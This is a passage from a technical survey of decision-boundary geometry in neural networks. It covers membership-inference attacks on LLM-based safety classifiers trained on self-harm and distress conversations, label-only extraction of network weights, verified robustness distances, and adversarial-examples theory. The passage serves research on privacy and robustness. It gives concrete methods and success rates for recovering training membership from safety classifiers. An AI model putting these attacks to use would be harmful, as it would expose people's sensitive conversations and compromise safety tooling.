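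Average accuracy can also make an attack look more useful than it is. An attacker who wants to expose a particular person needs few false alarms, and *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks find few members when false alarms are kept low. Newer work therefore often reports the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members).

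### Choosing the examples to attack

In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) use the boundary to choose which examples to attack. Safety classifiers flag harmful messages or users in distress, and their training data can include conversations about self-harm. The attack uses the classifier's probabilities, so it is not label-only.

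The researchers fine-tuned language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters as classifiers. The data were single prompts, longer conversations that included attempts to get around safety rules, and emotional-support and therapy conversations. For each kind of data, they trained two classifiers, A and B, on separate sets of 800 to 5,000 examples. To attack A, they used A's training examples as members and B's as non-members. They then swapped the roles to attack B.

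They scored each example in two ways. The loss score is the logarithm of the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the correct label. The other score, a simple form of a method called LiRA, subtracts the same logarithm for a reference model, which has not seen the example:

score = log p_target(correct label) − log p_reference(correct label).

Suppose a message is easy to classify, and the reference gives the correct label a probability of 0.98. A target that memorised the message might give it 1.00, but the score would still be only 0.02. If the message is ambiguous and the reference gives the correct label 0.30, a target that memorised it might give 0.90, for a score of 1.10. A target that was not trained on the message would probably also give about 0.30, for a score near zero. Members can therefore score much further above non-members on hard examples than on easy ones.

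This fits the earlier finding that members lie far from the boundary. A hard example would lie close to the target's boundary if the target had not been trained on it. Training moves the boundary away, and comparing the target with a model trained without the example reveals the move.

To find hard examples, the researchers trained a third classifier on separate data and kept the 20 examples per label for which it gave the correct label the lowest probability. They call these boundary examples, but the name is imprecise. With two labels, the boundary is where the probability is one half, so an example whose correct label gets 2 percent is a confident mistake and may be far from the boundary. The probabilities also come from the third classifier, so they relate to its boundary rather than the target's.

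An additional experiment on depression screening gives the clearest comparison of the two selections. The classifiers were based on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on 2,000 Reddit posts to distinguish posts in a depression forum from posts in four other health forums. The table gives the true-positive rates of the LiRA attack.

| Classifier | Examples attacked | At 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
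|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Ordinary selection | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 1B | Hardest 20 per label | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3B | Ordinary selection | 7.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3B | Hardest 20 per label | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The loss score did no better than chance under ordinary selection, finding about 1 and 5 percent of members at these two false-positive rates.

The rates for hard examples are based on very few posts. With twenty posts per label, there are 40 members and 40 non-members, so one false positive is 2.5 percent, and a limit of 1 percent allows none. For one classifier, the reported 37.5 percent is 15 posts out of 40, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 23 to 54 percent. The improvement is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but its exact size is not well known.

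For the safety classifiers, LiRA under ordinary selection identified between 1 and 49 percent of training examples at a 5 percent false-positive rate. The rates were highest for single prompts when the researchers retrained all of a model's weights. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the range was 7 to 19 percent. According to the abstract, an attacker can recover 19 percent of the conversations flagged for distress at this false-positive rate, 3.5 times as many as with existing methods alone. But the detailed results list 18.9 percent for one of these classifiers under ordinary selection, so the 19 percent may not measure the benefit of choosing hard examples.

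Choosing hard examples raised the AUC by 0.12 to 0.16 for safe messages and 0.04 to 0.08 for unsafe ones with LoRA. AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance.

### How much of the training set leaks

Selecting hard examples changes neither the model nor any example's score, so the gain doesn't mean that the whole training set leaks more. In the depression experiment, the selected members were 2 percent of the 2,000 training posts. At a 5 percent false positive rate, the attack on the 1-billion-parameter model found about 15 of them, with at most 2 false alarms. At the same rate, the ordinary attack would find about 280 members and raise 100 false alarms if applied to all 2,000 members and as many non-members. Selection therefore finds far fewer members, but about 88 percent of its positive results are correct, compared with 74 percent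 for the ordinary attack.

The average rate understates the risk for someone whose post is among the hard ones. The effect also extends beyond a few extreme cases. When Hughes and colleagues divided the single-prompt data into ten groups by the third classifier's confidence, the attack worked best on the group with the lowest confidence and was closer to chance on the group with the highest.

Repeating training examples widened the difference. Two copies of each raised the average AUC on hard examples by 0.11 and four copies by 0.14, while the AUC on other examples stayed between 0.50 and 0.59. Using paraphrases instead of exact copies lowered the AUC on hard examples by 0.08 to 0.10. Adding a little random noise to the classifier's scores lowered that AUC by 2 to 5 points and reduced accuracy by less than a point. However, if the noise changes with each query, an attacker could average it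 out by repeating the query.

The attack needs the target's probabilities and a reference model trained on similar data. A service that only blocks or allows a message would not reveal those probabilities. Commercial classifiers may also be trained on far more data than the few thousand examples used here, which could change how much they memorise.

### How bends in the boundary reveal a neuron

Recovering weights takes many more queries than inferring training data, but it needs no training data and no natural images. The attacker can start from random inputs, so it doesn't matter how many real images lie near the boundary. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover the weights of ReLU networks from labels alone.

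A small network with two inputs and three hidden neurons shows the idea:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, −x₁)

score = h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ − 2.

The label is A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The boundary is a hexagon with corners at (2, 2), (0, 2), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −2) and (2, 0), and points inside it are labeled B. The attacker sees only the label of each point they query.

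Binary search gives the attacker a first boundary point, say (−0.5, 1). They step 0.1 to the right, to (−0.4, 1), where the label is B, and then search upwards until the label changes at (−0.4, 1.2). The boundary therefore rises 0.2 over a step of 0.1 to the right, so its normal, the direction perpendicular to it, is (−2, 1). If the classifier has more than two inputs, the attacker repeats the search for each remaining coordinate.

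The attacker then follows the boundary in the direction (1, 2) as far as (0, 2). The next point on the same line, (0.1, 2.2), is no longer on the boundary. A new search finds the boundary at (0.1, 2), where it runs horizontally. While the same neurons stay active, the score is linear and the boundary is straight, so the bend at (0, 2) shows that some neuron switched on or off there. Here the third neuron switched off, because it is active only when x₁ is negative.

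One bend gives one point on the line where the neuron switches. The same neuron causes another bend at (0, −2), and the two points give the line x₁ = 0. The neuron's weights must be perpendicular to this line, so they are a multiple of (1, 0). The true weights are (−1, 0). Only the sign of the multiple matters, because it determines on which side of the line the neuron is active. The size can be chosen freely, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving the weight on its output leaves the score unchanged.

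With two inputs, any two corners lie on some line, so the attacker can't tell which corners belong to the same neuron. With three inputs, each bend is a line, and two such lines rarely lie in one plane unless the same neuron caused both, so the attacker can match bends to the same neuron. With d inputs, a bend has d − 2 dimensions, and the attacker checks whether two bends lie in one flat surface of d − 1 dimensions.

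Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to the second layer. A second-layer neuron's switching surface is bent in the original input space but flat in the space of first-layer outputs, so the attacker can apply the same method one layer at a time.

### Finding the sign

To find the sign, Carlini and colleagues follow the boundary away from a bend on both sides and measure how far they get before a neuron in a later layer switches. This usually happens sooner on the side where the neuron being tested is active, because its changing output adds to the changes in later layers. A single comparison can be wrong, so they take a majority vote over about 100 bends for some layers and 1,000 for others.

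*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) recovers the sign from bends the attacker has already collected. On the active side, the boundary's normal includes a contribution from the neuron's weights, so it tends to align more closely with them, pointing either the same way or the opposite way. At (0, 2) in the example, the normal is (−2, 1) on the left and (0, 1) on the right. The absolute value of its cosine with (1, 0) is 0.89 on the left and 0 on the right, which correctly suggests that the neuron is active on the left. At (0, −2), the absolute value is 0.71 on both sides, so that bend gives no evidence.

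A refined version of this test, with 50 bends per neuron, got 506 of 510 signs right in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Following the boundary from the same bends got 337 right. Both methods used exact information about the bends and the earlier layers, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

### Network sizes and query costs

Carlini and colleagues tested their method on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. Early layers needed a few thousand bends and later ones up to millions. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours. This was not a complete attack from labels, because the researchers calculated normals from the network's own gradients, did not count the time needed to group bends by neuron, and assumed they already knew every earlier layer exactly.

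Grouping alone would have made the attack impractical. Chen, Tang and colleagues (*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, 2026) estimate that the original method would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, to process 100,000 bends for the first layer of a network this size. Their faster method took 6.4 hours, although they too used gradients to find the bends in that test.

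The next table lists results obtained using only labels. The first four rows come from Chen, Tang and colleagues, and the last two from Ito and colleagues.

| Network | Part recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 | First layer, up to sign | 21 million |
| Same network | Second layer, up to sign | 1.8 billion |
| Same network | 26 of 64 neurons in the third layer, up to sign | 4.9 billion |
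| LeNet-5, a small image network | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 | Nearly all neurons | 5.3 billion |
| 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 | Nearly all neurons | 106 billion |

The last two rows are the first complete label-only extractions of trained deep ReLU networks. Carlini and colleagues had demonstrated a complete extraction, but on an artificial network whose weights made the signs easier to find. Ito and colleagues' copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of random inputs. The copies left out neurons that were active on at most 1 percent of random inputs. Those neurons might matter more on real images, for which the paper gives no agreement rate.

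The attack needs a very large number of queries for such small networks. The network with four hidden layers has only about 13,500 parameters, and the attack used nearly 400,000 queries for each one. At 10 cents per 1,000 queries, the same price used to estimate 25 cents for the membership test, copying this network would cost about $530,000. The attack uses almost all its queries to collect bends. Each bend takes about 265,000 queries because it requires two normals, and each normal requires a precise search for every pixel value.

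### Neurons that never switch

A more basic problem is that this method can't find a neuron that is active for every input, because such a neuron never bends the boundary. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks and found that the lowest rate at which neurons switched between active and inactive fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends the search found for a neuron was proportional to its switching rate, so finding the neurons that switch least often can take exponentially many queries.

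An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing, but missing even one that is always on introduces errors into every later layer. Ito and colleagues avoid this by recovering the combined effect of the always-on neurons from bends caused by neurons in the next layer. The copy behaves like the original as long as the missing neurons stay on.

These attacks also assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers as inputs and that the network computes with high precision. An image service that accepts only 256 levels for each pixel value would not let an attacker place points so exactly. Most of the attacks also require the attacker to know the number of layers and neurons, although *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses networks whose architecture is unknown.

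## Measured distances from natural images to the boundary

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on an image's distance from the boundary. A lower bound requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change up to a given size can alter the label.

A simple verifier computes, layer by layer, the range of each neuron's output over all allowed inputs, ending with a range for the scores. For the classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, changing both coordinates of the point (2, 1) by up to ε can lower the score from 5 to no less than 5 − 7ε. The label therefore can't change while ε is below 5/7, which is exactly the point's ℓ∞ distance from the boundary. In a deep network, the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, such as whether a particular ReLU neuron is active or not, and checks each one. A complete verifier always reaches an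 answer if it runs long enough, but the number of cases can double with every neuron.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 images at radius r. An attack changes the label of 37, a verifier proves that 940 are safe, and the other 23 remain undecided. Between 3.7 and 6.0 percent of these images are then within r of the boundary. A better attack can only raise the lower bound, and more time for the verifier can only reduce the upper bound. Many studies run only an attack, so the share they report is a lower bound.

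### Early measurements

In 2019, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used several optimisation programs to search for the closest boundary points. The programs almost always found the same point, but for fewer than 5 percent of images one type of program found a closer one. This suggests that the distances were nearly as short as possible, although programs that all start from the same image can miss the same closer point.

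The distances varied widely. One picture was measured at 2.14 from the boundary. If that is the true distance, the attack limited to 0.5 that succeeded on the picture of a ship could not succeed on this one. The network's input was 200 wavelet coefficients per picture, which describe the picture's main patterns, and it labelled only 84 percent of test images correctly. Its distances are therefore a poor guide to those of networks that take every pixel as input.

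In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, for 40 passes through the data. After each pass, they used DeepFool to estimate the average distance to the boundary for 1,000 randomly chosen images. The average jumped after the first pass and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. It kept falling even after the error rate had almost stopped improving.

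Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they moved closer as training went on. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that this is because the training loss penalises mistakes, which pulls the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them. An image that has just become correctly classified is therefore still close to the boundary. The researchers doubt that overfitting explains the overall fall in distance, because the error on test images was falling at the same time.

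All these distances are upper bounds, so part of the decline could come from DeepFool finding shorter changes later in training. The paper recommends checking the trend with a verifier. It reports the same trend for CIFAR-10, but its graphs cover only Fashion-MNIST and MNIST.

### Verified distances

In 2025, Bosman, Berger and colleagues published distributions of verified distances in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each image, they looked for the critical radius, the largest ℓ∞ change for which a verifier can prove the label stays correct. They first tested 12 ordinary ReLU networks on 100 training images and 100 test images of handwritten digits, leaving out any that a network misclassified.

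The search covered 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 and ran two verifications at a time, each with a one-hour limit. If one verification finds a label-changing input within 0.005, for example, that input also lies within every larger radius, so the program can stop the other verification if it is testing a larger one. Time-outs and other errors left a gap wider than one search step in only 2.6 percent of 2,301 cases, so these distances are close to exact.

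The average critical radius on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the networks, or about 7 to 17 brightness steps per pixel. Each network's smallest critical radius on a test image was between 0.001 and 0.011. The attack radius can change which network has more images near the boundary. At a radius of 0.012, one network with about 3,000 neurons had 7 percent of its training images within reach of the boundary, and another with about 1,000 neurons had none. At 0.04, the figures were 34 percent for the larger network and 51 percent for the smaller.

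For 11 of the 12 networks, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that researchers could therefore estimate a network's robustness without testing many images. Such estimates are risky for the images nearest the boundary. In one of the 11 networks, the radii for training images had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values puts only about 1 image in 10,000 below 0.01, but the smallest radius among that network's 95 images was 0.003. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, so it can easily miss a mismatch among a few extreme values.

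They also found no significant difference between training and test images, and Mickisch and colleagues found none either. But in the verified results, the average distance was higher for training images in ten networks and equal in the other two. All the networks used the same images, so these aren't twelve independent comparisons, but the pattern fits a real difference that is too small to detect with 100 images. The findings may therefore not conflict with membership inference, which relies on training images lying farther from the boundary. Membership inference also works best on networks that overfit badly, and most of these did not.

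An image close to one network's boundary may be far from another's. The rank correlation between two networks' critical radii averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and for one pair it was 0.13 on test images. An attacker who uses one network to pick images that are easy to attack would therefore often pick poorly for another network.

Verification was much less effective on colour photographs. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier returned no result at any radius for 19 to 62 percent of test images. On one ordinary network, the average proven radius for the remaining images rounded to 0.000, and the smallest successful change was on average 0.004 larger, or one brightness step. Most of those images were therefore within one brightness step per pixel value of the boundary.

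### Measuring the amount of boundary

A layer of paint of thickness ε on both sides of a wall of area A has a volume of about 2εA. In 1939 Hermann Weyl published a formula that extends this to curved surfaces in any number of dimensions, with correction terms that are negligible when ε is small. For a circle of radius 1, the ring of points within 0.1 of it has area π(1.1² − 0.9²) = 0.4π, which is exactly 2 × 0.1 times the circumference. Researchers can therefore estimate how much decision boundary a region contains by measuring the share of random points in the region that lie within ε of the boundary and dividing it by 2ε.

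In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) tested image classifiers by shifting every pixel value in training images by a random amount up to δ, then checking whether the fast gradient sign method could change the label with a further change of ε. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, δ was 0.05 and ε was 0.0025, less than one brightness step. They made a second measurement around boundary points, which they found by bisecting lines between training images of different classes.

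Ten networks were trained at each of six rates of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary near training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The amount of boundary around the boundary points between classes generally grew as the dropout rate rose. Fully connected networks showed no such regular pattern.

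This measure is better suited to comparing networks than to counting natural images near the boundary. It samples noisy copies of images, and in the MNIST experiments the noise could shift a pixel by 51 brightness steps. It also gives only a lower bound on how many of these copies are near the boundary, because the attack takes a single step and can miss a nearby boundary. Burfitt and colleagues found that after long training, gradients were often almost zero at points far from the boundary, which made the attack less effective there.

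### Fifty directions from the same image

Paiton and colleagues tested whether the boundary is close to an image in many directions or only at an isolated point. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then repeated the search for up to 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones.

If the boundary were a single flat surface, this search would end after one direction. The shortest change would be perpendicular to the surface, so any direction at right angles to that change would run parallel to the surface and never reach it. Finding more directions means that the boundary bends towards the image or that other parts of it are close by.

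The table shows the percentage of images whose label changed within a given ℓ2 distance along the first and tenth directions. It covers one ResNet-50 with ordinary training and one with adversarial training.

| Distance | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, first | Adversarial, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
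| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, almost every image had a boundary point within 0.25, and most had one at that distance in at least ten directions. A change of length 0.25 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is only about one brightness step per value. The changes became noticeable only beyond the 50th direction. On MNIST the distances were much larger. For an ordinary network, the radius had to be 2 for 98 percent of images to have a boundary point within it.

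For each image, the researchers also used binary search to find the boundary along 100 random combinations of the directions. The distance generally grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. They concluded that label-changing inputs are not isolated points and do not come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

The evidence that the boundary is close is weaker for combinations of the 50 directions than for the directions themselves. The results leave out every combination for which the boundary lay outside the range of valid pixel values. This removed up to 60 percent of the combinations for the ordinary network, probably including those with the most distant boundaries. The 50 directions are also fewer than 2 percent of the 3,072 available, and a random change to the whole image would still almost always run nearly parallel to the boundary.

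### How the boundary bends

A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R in every direction, and a flat surface has curvature 0. Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. If the closest boundary point is 0.1 from the image, the curvature there can't be more than 10, because a tighter bend would bring another part of the boundary closer.

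They measured curvature for 50 of the images, using networks with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU. To check their formula, they applied it to spheres. For spheres of radius 1 in ten dimensions, its average error was about 10⁻¹⁶, compared with about 150 for a formula from earlier research.

Every boundary point examined had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. With ordinary training, the average curvature near natural images tended to be negative, so the boundary mostly bent away from the images. It bent more strongly in the directions the attack had found than in random directions. Average curvature was higher at boundary points between an image and its adversarial example than at boundary points between two test images.

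### How adversarial training changes the distance

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from most images. In the table above, 46 percent of images were within 0.1 of an ordinary network's boundary. For the adversarially trained network, the distance that included the same share was between 0.5 and 1, so its boundary was typically five to ten times as far away. It was trained on adversarial changes of up to 0.5, but a change of that size still altered the label of 28 percent of the test images.

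The verified results show that adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the images, rather than only making it harder for attacks to find. Bosman and colleagues trained some of their networks on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps within a fixed limit. The average critical radius on training images rose from 0.073 to 0.290 for the digit network with about 3,000 neurons, from 0.030 to 0.270 for a smaller one, and from 0.009 to 0.027 for a network for German traffic signs.

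These gains can reduce accuracy. Accuracy on test images fell from 94 to 78 percent for the larger digit network and from 80 to 61 percent for the traffic-sign network, but rose from 76 to 80 percent for the smaller digit network. The averages include only correctly classified images, so some images drop out of the comparison when a network becomes less accurate.

Verification mostly failed on CIFAR-10, so attacks show the effect of adversarial training most clearly. For one convolutional network with ordinary training, a PGD attack limited to 4 brightness steps per pixel value changed the label of 95 percent of the images that the network had classified correctly. After adversarial training, the same attack changed the label of 20 percent, and an attack limited to 8 brightness steps changed 40 percent. These percentages are lower bounds because an attack can miss boundary points within the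 limit, and without a verifier the number of images it missed is unknown.

Adversarial training also makes verification harder. For the smaller digit network, the number of verifications that timed out rose from 3 to 178. The gap between the proven share and the attacked share can therefore be widest for the networks whose boundaries are farthest from the images.

Mickisch and colleagues found that adversarial training largely prevented the decline in distance. When they replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples, the average distance on Fashion-MNIST stayed fairly high, and on MNIST it ended up nearly twice as large as with ordinary training. The boundary still moved closer to misclassified images. Since the same network design could keep the boundary farther away on average, the decline isn't simply due to a lack of capacity.

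The training method also mattered more than the network's design in the experiments by Paiton and colleagues. After ordinary training, images were at similar distances from the boundary in a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially in the directions the attack had found. It also brought a greater variety of classes close to most images, so an attacker may have more wrong labels to choose from, although reaching them would take a larger change to the image.

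### Sampling error

Suppose that the 37 images in the earlier example are the only ones of the 1,000 within r, so the measured share is 3.7 percent. Another random sample of 1,000 would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.037 × 0.963/1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of 2.5 to 4.9 percent, but this method is unreliable for small shares. The Wilson interval works better. For a measured share p, a sample of n images and z = 1.96, its ends are

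(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With 37 images out of 1,000, this gives about 2.7 to 5.1 percent.

If 23 more images are unresolved, the share in the sample could be as high as 6.0 percent, and the interval around that figure has an upper end of 7.6 percent. The population's share could then plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 7.6 percent. Testing more images reduces the uncertainty from sampling but not the uncertainty from unresolved images, because a larger sample will contain more of them too.

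With only 100 images, the intervals are wide. They run from 37 to 56 percent for the 46 percent in the table, and from 2 to 11 percent for the adversarially trained network's 5 percent. The difference between the two networks is far too large to be chance, but the 5 percent is only a rough estimate.

Finding no cases doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Finding none in 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.03 percent. For the digit network where no training images were found within 0.012 of the boundary, only 99 were tested, so the true rate could be as high as 3 percent.

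A large sample can also be too small to measure a rare event precisely. Burfitt and colleagues calculate that with 100,000 random points, the chance of an error of 0.01 or more is about 2 in a billion. But if the true share is 0.001, an error of 0.01 would be ten times the share. The standard error would then be 0.0001, or 10 percent of the share, which is small enough to distinguish networks that differ a lot but not ones that differ slightly.

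### Which images and which norm

These calculations assume that the images are a random sample of the inputs of interest. But Bosman and colleagues tested each network only on images it classified correctly, and Paiton and colleagues used only images that both of their networks classified correctly. Since misclassified images tend to lie closer to the boundary, leaving them out lowers the measured share within r. For example, if a network is 90 percent accurate, and 3.7 percent of its correctly classified images and 30 percent of its misclassified ones lie within r, the overall share is 0.9 × 3.7 + 0.1 × 30, or 6.3 percent.

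Misclassified images count towards the boundary susceptibility probability, which concerns any change in the predicted label. The classifier already labels them wrongly, so they are irrelevant to how often an attack turns a correct label into a wrong one.

The choice of norm matters much more for images than for the classifier with two inputs. A linear classifier's ℓ2 distance is the score gap divided by the length of the weight vector, while its ℓ∞ distance is the same gap divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 3,072 inputs, the ℓ2 distance can be up to √3,072, or about 55, times the ℓ∞ distance. If the weights are random draws from a normal distribution, the ratio is typically about √(2 × 3,072/π), or 44.

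A common ℓ∞ limit of 8 brightness steps, or 0.031, would then correspond to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4. This conversion is rough because real boundaries are not flat and their weights are not random. For the adversarially trained network in the table, 28 percent of images were within 0.5 of the boundary and 97 percent within 2. That network would look fairly robust under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, but an ℓ∞ limit of 8 brightness steps could allow attacks to succeed on well over half of the same images.

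## Rare errors near typical inputs in the concentric-spheres experiment

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks classify most images correctly, yet a barely visible change to almost any image is enough to reach a boundary point. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first released as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied why networks don't misclassify more test images when wrong labels are so close. They used artificial data simple enough to analyse mathematically.

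### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Each input is a list of 500 numbers that gives a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point lies on, and it could do so perfectly by checking whether the point's distance from the centre is above 1.15.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units on 50 million different points. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, so its error rate on either sphere is unlikely to be above 3 in 10 million.

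Next, the researchers searched for errors by starting from a random point and taking small steps that made the correct answer less likely. They moved the point back onto its sphere after every step, so the correct label never changed and any change in the predicted label was a mistake. The search stopped at the first mistake. On the inner sphere, the average straight-line distance from the starting point to the mistake was only 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

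It matters that the search stayed on the sphere, because a boundary point within 0.18 of an inner point is unremarkable for this data. Even the perfect classifier has its boundary only 0.15 from every inner point, since it has to separate two spheres that are 0.3 apart. Surprisingly, the network mislabels points on the inner sphere itself, and almost any random point has such a mistake nearby.

With the same training procedure in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, although it could have missed some. The average distance to an error settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and at 0.18 in 500.

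### Almost never wrong, with most coefficients wrong

A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and so close. It squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up, so its boundary is an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the input, the boundary is the set of points z where

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

The network classifies every point correctly exactly when every coefficient αᵢ is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. A larger coefficient causes errors on the inner sphere, and a smaller one causes errors on the outer sphere.

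Suppose that half the coefficients are 1.1 and the other half are 0.49, so all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates. The sum is then about 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.795, which is below 1, so the label is correct. An error requires about 84 percent of the squared length to be in the first group, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10³⁰. But an attacker can shift length from the second group to the first, and moving a typical point by about 0.37 is enough to cause an error.

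The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained behaved similarly. A network trained on unlimited data learned perfect coefficients. One trained on 1 million points made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in one place, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in another. Both rates are far too low for random testing to detect.

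Training can create such errors. When the researchers started from perfect coefficients and continued training, the average loss on test points kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and training can increase that confidence by moving some coefficients out of range.

### Why a flat boundary keeps errors farthest away

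The geometry is easiest to see with normally distributed inputs. Suppose each input has 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates, as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, all of them beyond a flat boundary.

Only the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary affects whether an input is an error. One percent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the boundary must be at 2.33. The median input has a value of 0 in this coordinate, so the median distance to an error is 2.33. An input's squared length is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1, so its length is about √3,072, or 55. The median distance to an error is therefore about 4 percent of a typical input's length.

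If the 1 percent of inputs that the classifier gets wrong is instead split evenly between two opposite sides, the boundaries lie at ±2.58, and the median distance to the nearer one falls to 1.90. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that no arrangement keeps errors farther from typical inputs than a single flat boundary does. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal number is below a. If a set of errors has probability Φ(a), a random input is within distance η of it with probability at least Φ(a + η). For a 1 percent error rate, a is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99 percent are within 4.65.

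Making errors rarer helps surprisingly little. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from one input in a hundred to one in a million, only roughly doubles the distance to a flat boundary, from 2.33 to 4.75.

On a sphere, the best arrangement is a cap, the piece that a flat cut removes. One coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. For an error rate μ, the average distance to an error is therefore at most about

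Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

In 500 dimensions with a 1 percent error rate, this limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three designs and five training-set sizes and measured them at several points during training. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit.

The network with no observed errors did somewhat worse than the theorem's limit. A cap of errors 0.18 from typical points would cover about 3 in 100,000 points on the sphere, so it would have caused a few hundred errors among the 10 million inner test points. The network made no errors on those test points, so the errors it has elsewhere on the sphere are closer to typical points than the theorem requires.

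The theorem also does not rule out a classifier with no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses distances between points to build a robust classifier for the same kind of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. A new point therefore has many neighbours within a distance slightly above 1.41 if it is on the inner sphere, and none if it is on the outer one. This remains true if the point is moved by up to 0.0375, an eighth of the gap between the spheres.

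### Theorems that hold for any classifier

The spheres theorem starts from a known error rate. Later theorems instead make assumptions about how the data are spread out, and they apply even to a classifier that is perfect on the data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) emphasises this difference.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider a class spread over a sphere whose density is never more than V times the uniform density. The classifier assigns this class to at most half of the sphere. A random point from the class is then either misclassified or within ε of a different label with probability at least

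1 − V √(π/8) e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

For a class spread evenly over half of a 500-dimensional sphere, V is 2. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 90 percent. The formula does not apply to the concentric spheres because the classes there differ in radius.

A similar theorem covers images whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. If U is the highest density of the class, where 1 means uniform, the probability for an ℓ2 change of ε is at least

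1 − U e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

With U = 2 and ε = 1, this is over 99.9 percent, even though opposite corners of the space of CIFAR-sized images are 55 apart. The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞ changes, usually guaranteeing nothing at sizes that would interest an attacker.

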